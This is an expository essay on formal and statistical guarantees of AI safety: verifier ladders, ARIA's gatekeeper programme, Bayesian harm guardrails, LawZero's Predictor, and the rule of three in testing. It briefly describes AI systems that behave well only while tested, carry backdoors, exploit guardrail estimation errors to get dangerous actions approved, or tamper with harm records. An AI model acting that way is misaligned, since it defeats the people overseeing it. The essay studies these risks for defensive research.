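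### Three ladders of ambition

The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against their own models | Plain language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | Standardised tests |
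| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are faithful simplifications of physical law | Logic in which neural networks define some of the terms | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI, with a human audit of each | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
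| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

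Level 5, the top of the world-model ladder, has no world model. A proof that covers only the controller's commands cannot fail because of a wrong description of the corridor, but it gives no information about collisions. Level 4 could in principle provide that information, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that deriving a model of a real place from physics would take an immense amount of computing. Even with perfect physics, determining whether a molecule is toxic to people would require facts about human cells.

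They expect AI to write most of the model when the surroundings are complicated. A language model could write probabilistic programs for experts to audit, or a system could learn a probability distribution over many possible models, as Bengio has proposed. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and the paper places models made this way at level 4 or 5. That seems generous for a model like the hospital robot's, whose probabilities come from records and estimates rather than physical law, and level 3 describes it better.

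On the specification ladder, a limit on collisions belongs at level 3, because a computer can easily recognise a collision in the world model. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is far harder to write. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens to them, so the world model would have to include both. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

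Dalrymple and colleagues hold that only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier ladder give strong guarantees. Up to level 5, a verifier can find failures, but if it finds none, it cannot calculate how many it missed. Levels 6 and 7 would catch every failure if they ran forever, but any actual run stops, and the verifier cannot then calculate how much it has left uncovered. Value iteration from below has the same weakness, which is why PRISM and Storm could stop too soon and report too low a probability. At level 8 the verifier can calculate how much is left uncovered, and at level 9 it has a sound bound.

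Level 10 matters less than its position suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people need not read a formal proof if they trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long. An untrustworthy AI can therefore find the proof. They suggest training such an AI only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it learns little about the outside world and cannot act on it.

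A high level on one of the three ladders does not make up for a low level on another. A level 9 verifier working with a level 1 world model gives a sound bound on the probability of harm in a black-box simulator. If the simulator has learned that people always step aside for robots, the ward will be dangerous despite an excellent bound.

### The case against relying on tests

A test before release can use a numerical limit too. David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, made the comparison in a plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious long-term research. In a typical evaluation, as Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes it, testers choose a finite set of questions, sample a model's answers, and approve its release if at most *p*% are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke unsafe answers, and the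 developer releases the model if they find none. Dalrymple wants the percentage to hold for every initial condition in an infinite family of plausible ones:

for every *C* in *I*, P(unsafe | *C*) ≤ *p*%

Here *C* is an initial condition of the environment and *I* is the family. The number *p* could be the same as in the evaluation, but the words "for every" change the claim, because no finite list of questions can establish a statement about an infinite family without further assumptions.

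One problem with testing is that users do things that testers did not try. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Users can also put a model inside larger programs that call it repeatedly, which multiplies the situations it may face. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Somebody may also have planted a backdoor, a hidden fault that only a secret trigger activates.

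Conditions of use also change after the tests. In the paper's example, a self-driving car completes a million miles safely, but human drivers then get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Capable AI would change the world in which people use it. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only until it is over. A longer test would not help much, since the system would behave well for longer.

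Dalrymple and colleagues would keep tests, and they describe ways to make them stronger. If a car's camera and its laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. But thick fog could blind both at once, and the true figure would then be much closer to one in a thousand. The one-in-a-million figure depends on the assumption of independence, which is itself a small world model.

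These are convincing objections to treating a clean test record as a guarantee, but a world model can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can dispute a written claim that visitors walk at under two metres per second, but has no stated claim to dispute if the assumption is only implicit in the choice of test questions. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though critics doubt that a world model can be accurate enough for the calculated number to mean much.

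They also recommend run-time monitors, like those of Mitsch and colleagues, and a simpler backup system that can take over when events depart from the model, since switching off is not always safe, for example in a moving car. A developer can also seek approval for a limited period, after which the system stops or changes to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. The proof then has to cover a shorter period.

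### Where the proposal came from

The guaranteed-safe AI paper argues, as Bringsjord did, for relying on proof rather than testing. Its reference list gives no evidence that the proposal grew out of the earlier work in machine ethics. The list includes Isaac Asimov among the early voices on the dangers of machines, but nothing by Bringsjord, Arkoudas, Arkin, Dennis or Horty.

The paper does cite Hansson and Jonsson's article on PCTL, textbooks on model checking, research on supermartingale certificates, and work on verified AI by its co-author Sanjit Seshia. It names the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, as arguably the first system with separate components for modelling, specification and verification. The acknowledgements thank Eric Drexler for an earlier scheme that divided an AI system into parts with separate tasks, and credit the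 Bletchley Summit on AI safety, where several authors discovered how similar their plans were.

One of those plans does use the word "deontic". In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an online essay from December 2022, Dalrymple (who writes as davidad) proposed a "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis". It holds that people can identify a set of understandable features of the world's future such that, if all of them stay near zero, humanity very probably survives. The features would mark boundaries that an AI must not cross, and nobody would have to formalise everything that people value. The discussion below the essay cites law as a precedent, which has reduced bad conduct by drawing increasingly precise lines around it.

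Like deontic ethics, the hypothesis relies on limits on conduct rather than a goal to maximise. But the essay uses no operators for obligation or permission, and whether a feature is "near 0" is a matter of degree. The essay takes its technical tools from probability theory and model checking.

Machine ethics and guaranteed-safe AI therefore appear to be separate traditions with a common background in formal logic. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" does not cite the machine ethicists or depend on their work, though some of its seventeen authors may have read them. In the one clear case of borrowing, machine ethicists took a tool from probabilistic verification when Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used the PRISM model checker to analyse their rescue robot.

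The separation had a drawback, because the machine ethicists had worked on a problem that the newer proposal also faces. Chisholm's puzzle about the surgeon concerns what someone ought to do after breaking a rule, and the number ψ(π, *m*) does not provide an answer. The paper comes close to one in an example where a self-driving car follows a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by importance, and keeps to a smaller core specification if it leaves the conditions for which engineers verified it. The rulebook resembles the ranked rules of Dennis and colleagues' unmanned aircraft, but the paper takes it from other research on self-driving cars.

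### The gatekeeper plan

ARIA backed Dalrymple's programme, called Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. The thesis that launched it in early 2024 proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI whose job is to understand what another AI would do in the real world and to make sure that it operates only within agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted to build it from existing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) in three steps:

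1. AI systems help experts to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and a specification of safety and success in terms of that model.
2. AI systems search for proofs that limit the probability of harm, and a simple, formally verified program checks the results.
3. A training process turns a powerful frontier model into a neural network for the task at hand, in a form that the verifier can handle.

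The finished system would also have a backup policy that satisfies the specification in more situations but performs the task less well. For an electricity grid, the main neural network might shift power between batteries and power stations second by second, and the backup would take over whenever the verifier could not show that the neural network's next action was safe.

Each technical area of the programme was meant to refute a particular doubt. Work on modelling languages and proof checkers would show that people can formally specify safety in the real world. Work on machine learning would show that a provably safe system could compete with an ordinary one, and the applications would show that people would use it. Dalrymple suggested electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks, and aimed for at least one demonstration in a field where full use would be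 worth billions of pounds.

The plan also had a political purpose. Dalrymple described a game in which the leading players decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until humanity can defend itself against rogue AI. If the restriction lasts decades and the restricted AI yields almost nothing, each player does better by refusing. If it lasts less than 15 years and yields more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, agreement is stable in the model because no player gains by leaving while the others stay. A successful programme was supposed to convince the players that these latter conditions held. The conclusion depends on assumptions about what the players want and what they believe about one another, and a working power-grid controller would be only indirect evidence for either.

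An early revision of the thesis had already lowered the technical standard slightly. The first version aimed for sound bounds. The revised version also accepted estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided that the verifier actively searches for the worst cases. This set the target at levels 7 to 9 of the verifier ladder. Level 7 is below the range for which Dalrymple and colleagues claim strong guarantees. The change made success more likely, but a system that passed at level 7 could still have an unknown amount of risk.

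### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the agency cancelled its selection of a team for the main machine-learning project, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, so a specialist team would have spent its money on abilities that general models were about to acquire. When Dalrymple mentioned to colleagues that the selection would probably end without a winner, the agency's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop it.

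The project would have received £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget. The money went instead to the tools for modelling, specification and proof, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme thesis, published in May 2026. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper and had become programme director by then, wrote this version.

Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. Frontier AI has progressed rapidly, which explains the transfer of the £18 million, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. This abandons the main political purpose of the original 2024 plan, in which each demonstration was supposed to help persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. In 2026, a verified component is valuable because an attacker cannot exploit it,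 even if others do not agree to use a gatekeeper.

The programme has therefore begun with cybersecurity. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now send data over the internet, where AI is making capable attackers more common. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect these connections. The US defence research agency DARPA had shown a decade earlier that the approach could work. In its HACMS programme, verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs required a great deal of expert labour, and more for each additional piece of software, but Ammann is betting that AI can now do that work.

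Proofs about software are mostly Boolean. A firewall either has a flaw of the specified kind or does not, and in the interview Dalrymple valued such proofs because they must cover all cases, not only those tested. The best-funded attempt to put a number on the risk from AI has thus started in a field where the usual goal is to rule out a flaw entirely rather than bound its probability. Software is a reasonable place to start because a program's behaviour follows from its code and hardware, so the verifier needs few assumptions about people or weather, and engineers get results quickly. But early successes will be little evidence of whether anyone can calculate a useful bound on the risk from a robot working among patients.

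Ammann plans to move from there to harder systems, from deterministic models to probabilistic ones and then to models with Knightian uncertainty. Possible applications include medical devices, transport and the electricity grid. An exact proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be unattainable, and Ammann expects to rely on certificates that AI systems find and a small program checks. Such certificates belong to the same family as supermartingale certificates, which can take more than a day to construct even in five dimensions, and a national grid has vastly more dimensions than that.

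As machines take over the search for proofs, the mistakes that matter most will be in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read and judge. The programme also funds research on this problem, including ways for the people affected to decide how much risk to accept. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The May 2026 thesis sets out plans and open questions but reports no finished application.

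### Harm compared with doing nothing

The kind of specification has stayed the same through all these changes. In 2024 Dalrymple's example was an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. Ammann still uses an upper limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual" as an example of what the new tools should be able to express.

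Such a limit differs from a limit on the number of accidents or on the increase in accidents. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients on a ward fall when the delivery robot is switched off, and 12 fall when it is running. Nine of the 12 would have fallen anyway, and three fall only because of the robot, which also prevents one fall. The total is 12 and the increase is two, but the specification counts the three falls the robot causes without subtracting the one it prevents.

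No ordinary trial could find that figure. A trial can measure the 10 and the 12, but nobody can observe the same patient's stay both with the robot running and with it switched off. From those numbers alone, the robot might have caused as few as two falls (if it prevented none) or as many as 12 (if it prevented all of the original 10). To narrow that range, the verifier needs a world model in which it can follow the same patient with and without the robot. The specification therefore depends on the world model more than a simple limit on collisions does, because an error in either version of events changes the result.

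Comparing harm with what would happen if the robot did nothing also brings back a distinction that strict moral rules often make, between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In the intensive-care example, one robot could end a patient's life support so that her organs could save five people. A low limit on harm relative to doing nothing forbids this, because she would have lived if the robot had done nothing. The five deaths do not count against the robot, since they would have happened anyway. But the other robot may withhold the painkiller, because its patient would be in just as much pain if it did nothing. To make it give him the drug, the hospital would have to add a requirement that the robot do its job.

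## Bounding harm when the right model of the world is unknown, 2024 to 2026

A verifier needs a world model, but nobody can be sure which model is right for a robot in a busy hospital corridor. Several models may fit the robot's records equally well but predict different outcomes when it drives past a patient on crutches. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose keeping many models and weighting them by how well they fit the data. A guardrail, a program that decides which actions an agent may take, then rejects an action if any plausible model gives it too high a probability of harm.

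The guardrail checks each action just before the agent takes it. Tests before release instead judge an AI in general by trying it on special cases, and Bengio describes them as spot checks in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

Bengio and colleagues compare the models to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. If the committee adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it cannot underestimate the danger, but one eccentric member can then veto every action. The method therefore ignores members whose theories have become implausible given the data.

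### From data to weights

In the paper, each model is a "theory", written τ. A theory gives a probability to every possible observation, and also to harm in a situation *x*, which includes the action under consideration. Harm is a yes-or-no event *H*, which designers can define as they like. They give each theory a prior weight P(τ) before any data arrive, and the prior weights add up to 1. After the data *D*, Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight:

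P(τ | *D*) ∝ P(τ) × P_τ(*D*)

Here P_τ(*D*) is the probability of the observed data under theory τ. If today's observation has a probability of 0.8 under one theory and 0.2 under another, the ratio of their weights shifts by a factor of four in favour of the first.

The paper's results rest on these assumptions:

- the theories form a finite or countable collection, so that someone could in principle list them;
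- one of them, τ₀, is true, meaning that it describes exactly the process that generates the data;
- τ₀ has a prior weight above zero;
- the system knows the posterior weights and each theory's probability of harm.

The second assumption, that the collection contains the true model, is by far the strongest, and the guarantees lapse if it is false. Earlier methods for blocking an agent's risky actions, known as probabilistic shields, assumed even more, because the designer had to know the true model already.

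### When observations are independent

The simpler result also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that no two theories describe the same distribution. Then, with probability 1, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1, and from some point on it is always the largest. The proof uses a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949, which shows that the posterior converges to the true theory, except perhaps when that theory belongs to a set whose total prior weight is zero. Since τ₀ has positive prior weight, it cannot belong to such a set.

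To bound the harm, the guardrail finds the theory τ̃ for which posterior weight times probability of harm is largest. Once there are enough data,

P(*H* | *x*, τ₀, *D*) ≤ P(*H* | *x*, τ̃, *D*)

τ̃ is chosen so that its weight times its probability of harm is at least as large as the true theory's. The true theory by now has the greatest weight, so τ̃'s weight is no larger. τ̃'s probability of harm must therefore be at least as large as the true theory's.

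The theorem shows that the bound holds once there is enough data, but it gives no way to tell when there is enough, so a hospital could rely on the bound too early. A robot's observations are also not independent, since what it has already learned affects where it goes next.

### When each observation can depend on earlier ones

The general result drops the independence assumption and allows two theories to describe the same process. The true theory may then never have the most weight, but the guardrail requires only that its weight not fall too far. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the prior weight is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the weight always stays at or above 0.01.

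The proof relies on supermartingales, like the safety certificates for continuous systems. Let *W* be 1 divided by the weight of the true theory. Each new observation multiplies *W* by the probability that the weighted mixture of all theories gave to the observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave it. The expected value of this ratio weights each possible observation by its true probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of the mixture's probabilities. That sum is at most 1, so the expected next value of *W* is never above its present value. As with the certificates, this limits how far *W* is likely to climb, and the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%.

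The guardrail now needs a definition of "plausible". It sorts the theories by weight, heaviest first, and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier ones. A small α keeps more theories and is more cautious. If α is below δ × P(τ₀), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and in every situation:

P(*H* | *x*, τ₀, *D*) ≤ the highest P(*H* | *x*, τ, *D*) among the plausible theories

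The weight of the true theory stays at or above δ × P(τ₀), which is more than α, and the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1. The true theory therefore always passes the test for plausibility, so the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory is at least the probability under the true one. Unlike the bound for independent data, this one needs no waiting period.

The paper also gives a weaker bound that needs no plausible set. This bound is the largest product of weight and harm, divided by δ × P(τ₀). Because the divisor can be tiny, the bound is often above 1 and therefore useless.

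### Three theories about one ward

Suppose the delivery robot is about to cross a ward at full speed, and three theories have survived the data:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm | Plausible if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: people step aside | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 1 |
| B: some patients cannot step aside | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.091 |
| C: the brakes slip on the new floor | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

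The last column follows from the definition. B has 0.09 of the 0.99 that A and B have together, or 9.1%, and C has 0.01 of the total of 1, or 1%.

The weighted average of the three probabilities of harm is about 0.006, and most of it comes from C. The cautious bound depends on the caution setting, α. With α at 0.05, the guardrail leaves out C as implausible and the bound is 0.01. With α at 0.01 or lower, it keeps C and the bound is 0.5. With α at 0.2, it keeps only A and the bound is 0.0001, which is far below the average and so not cautious. If the hospital's limit is 0.02, then on the same data the robot may cross with α at 0.05 or 0.2 but must stop with α at 0.01.

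The theorem offers a way to choose α, but the result depends on the level of guarantee the designer wants and on the theories' prior weights. Suppose each theory started with a prior weight of one third. For a 95% guarantee, α has to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. A designer can set it at 0.016, which excludes C and gives a bound of 0.01. For a 99% guarantee, α has to be below 0.0033, so C stays and the bound is 0.5. If C had instead started at 0.1, a 95% guarantee that covers the possibility of C being true would need α below 0.005, and C would stay.

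The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many possible histories, not the probability that this particular crossing is safe. If C were true, its weight would ever fall below 0.0167 in at most one history in twenty.

Larger collections of theories make the difficulty worse. With a million theories of equal prior weight, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00000005, and any theory that survives such a lenient test can block an action. Designers have good reason to include as many theories as possible, because the true one must be among them, but each addition can make the guardrail more restrictive.

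The rule for independent data needs no α. It selects C, which has the largest product in the table, and gives a bound of 0.5.

### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling problem with ten arms to pull. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both its list and one hidden list of the same length have a 1. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden lists, updates them after every pull, and chooses arms at random, favoring those it expects to give high rewards.

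An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but it ends early if a reward exceeds a certain threshold, which makes the machine explode. The threshold is roughly the best arm's expected average reward, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

Each guardrail blocked an arm if its estimate of the probability of an explosion exceeded a limit. One used the rule for independent data, although the data were not independent. Another used the plausible set with various values of α, a third used the weighted average over all theories, and a fourth cheated by using the true theory. Over 10,000 episodes, the results were as follows:

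- With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent.
- With α close to 0, it blocked almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. The rule for independent data was similarly restrictive.
- With α in between, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.
- The weighted average caused no explosions when the limit was low, but many when it was higher.

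The paper reports explosions and rewards but gives no separate rate for safe actions refused. However, the "almost all actions" refused must include many safe ones, and the paper confirms that the cautious estimates tended to be higher than the true probabilities. In this experiment, the plausible set had no clear advantage over simple averaging. The theorem also guarantees little at most values of α, because each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024. It guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005.

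A second test let the agent pull arms at random, without blocking or explosions, and recorded how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The bound met this standard more often than the theorem guarantees, but the good overall record came from less dangerous arms, where an error matters less. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk from arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

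Even the cheating guardrail, which has perfect knowledge of the world, allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per pull. If every pull carries exactly that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Jackson and Smith found the same weakness in moral thresholds, which limit the risk of each act but not the total risk.

### What a working guardrail would still need

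The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is excess caution. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and nobody has a general limit on how much this would hamper an agent. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would count as evidence against such theories.

Computing the weights is another problem. The experiment had only 1,024 theories, so everything could be calculated exactly, but a useful collection of theories about a hospital would be far too large for that. The proposed solution is amortised inference, in which engineers train a neural network in advance to estimate the answers quickly. The guardrail must also search for the most alarming plausible theory before every action. The paper acknowledges that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the weights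 alone, and suggests sampling methods borrowed from optimisation.

A complete theory of the surroundings may also be too large to handle, so Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that work with partial explanations, much as people imagine a few ways a plan could go wrong. Designers would have to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability. A neural network's estimates also contain errors, and an agent that learns to find them could get dangerous actions approved. A bound that is sound when calculated from exact weights is not sound when the weights are estimates, unless someone can also bound the error.

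The method has an advantage when the agent might tamper with the records of harm. One theory might define *H* as "harm has occurred" and another as "the system has recorded harm". As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, both probably remain plausible. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first tampering attempt, before there is any example to learn from.

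### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) made the guardrail part of a larger plan. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. The Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. People could use it for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. They could also use it as a guardrail that calculates the probability of various harms from another AI's proposed action and compares these probabilities with a chosen tolerance.

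The plan contains no equations. One of its main claims is that a Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. Bengio had made the same point about the 2024 bound, which requires unlimited computing power but not unlimited data. More computing power does reduce errors in calculation. But even a perfect computer would still assign weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to the three theories about the ward, and only more data could show whether the brakes slip.

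Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, it started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. He wants that scale because he thinks a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors.

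### LawZero's safety case of 2026

LawZero's fullest mathematical account is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The Predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that it can learn from human writing without taking every claim as fact. Training never rewards it for how its answers affect the world, which is meant to keep it from acquiring goals.

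A separate program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If 12 of every 1,000 patients on a ward fall when a system gives advice and 10 fall when it gives none, the increase in log-odds is about 0.18. This comparison uses only the two totals, so it avoids a difficulty with ARIA's example of harm relative to doing nothing, where the result depends on which patients would have fallen anyway.

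A limit on log-odds restricts the relative increase in risk. If the limit is a doubling of the odds, the program withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000, but releases one that raises it from 50% to 60%, which adds far more expected harm.

The rule also omits the most distinctive feature of the 2024 method, which is using the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. It instead uses the Predictor's single probability of harm, which approximates the average over all theories. For the robot on the ward, this gives 0.006 instead of 0.5, so any extra caution has to come from a strict threshold.

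The main theorem bounds something different again, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a fixed amount. The theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

The proof groups randomly initialised Predictors by how far their answers are from the correct posterior probabilities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in 10,000. The proof applies both limits to each group and adds up the results.

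Almost everything therefore depends on *C* and *R*, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither is directly computable in practice. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate slow psychological harm, could cause all the errors at once, and the probability would then be closer to 1%. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small" under stated conditions,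 but nobody has calculated a figure for any actual system.

The framework again requires the models under consideration to include a correct model of the world, with a prior weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues defend this by allowing models of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which could express every known scientific theory. They also judge danger by the posterior probabilities rather than by what would actually happen. They leave open whether a finite set of data is enough to recognise the relevant hazards. They must also assume that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk, and as future work they suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

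The paper sets requirements for the process that would label the training data, but it provides no finished algorithm and reports no working system. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. In late 2026, LawZero said it still expected its Scientist AI to provide guardrails. An experiment listed on its research page shows that existing language models can detect noise added to their internal activations. This result bears on whether a model could notice that it is in training, but the experiment does not test a bound on harm.

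## What tests can show, from flight software in 1993 to language models in 2026

A hospital can also estimate an upper limit on its robot's risk without a world model, by letting the robot make deliveries and counting the collisions. A record with no collisions limits how high the risk can plausibly be, though it does not prove that the risk is zero.

Suppose each delivery has the same probability *p* of a collision, independently of the others. The probability of *n* deliveries in a row without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester finds the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

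(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper limit on the risk, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

To support a limit of 0.0005 per delivery, the robot needs 6,000 deliveries without a collision, which takes about seven months at 27 a day. If the same limit applies to a whole year, the risk per delivery has to be about one in 20 million. The hospital would then need 60 million collision-free deliveries, which would take about 6,000 years.

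Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. Likewise, if hospital staff report only half of all collisions, the robot needs twice as many deliveries to establish the same limit. The rule can also make a rare effect look common, because a small trial gives a high limit however safe the drug is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators want companies to apply the rule to side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale, and the resulting frequency can be higher than the real one.

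### A million years of flight software

Aviation guidance asks for at most about one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing for that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be about 114 years.

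They then examined two ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers have already fixed. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs had been fixed, but waiting for the last one to appear would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

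The second way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs every second. If the failures are independent, two versions will rarely fail together and the system's risk of failure is about one in 100 million per hour, but without independence it could be as high as about 1% per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous errors than it would predict.

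Testing cannot show that software versions fail independently where that assumption matters most. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a risk more than 300 times too low.

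In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) were similarly pessimistic about what testing can show. A Bayesian calculation shows why. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every possible failure rate for a program as equally likely. After a year without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance of a failure in the next year, and the same holds for any other length of time. Anyone who claims much higher reliability must be relying on something besides the test, such as a proof or experience with similar programs.

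*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its highest safety level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Self-driving cars

Cars have a less demanding benchmark than airliners, because human drivers have many more accidents. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show the same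 for injuries.

These figures assume no deaths during the test. A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. To have a 90% chance of passing, a fleet would have to be about 28 times safer than human drivers. The test therefore rejects most fleets that are only somewhat better than human drivers.

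Estimating the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even longer.

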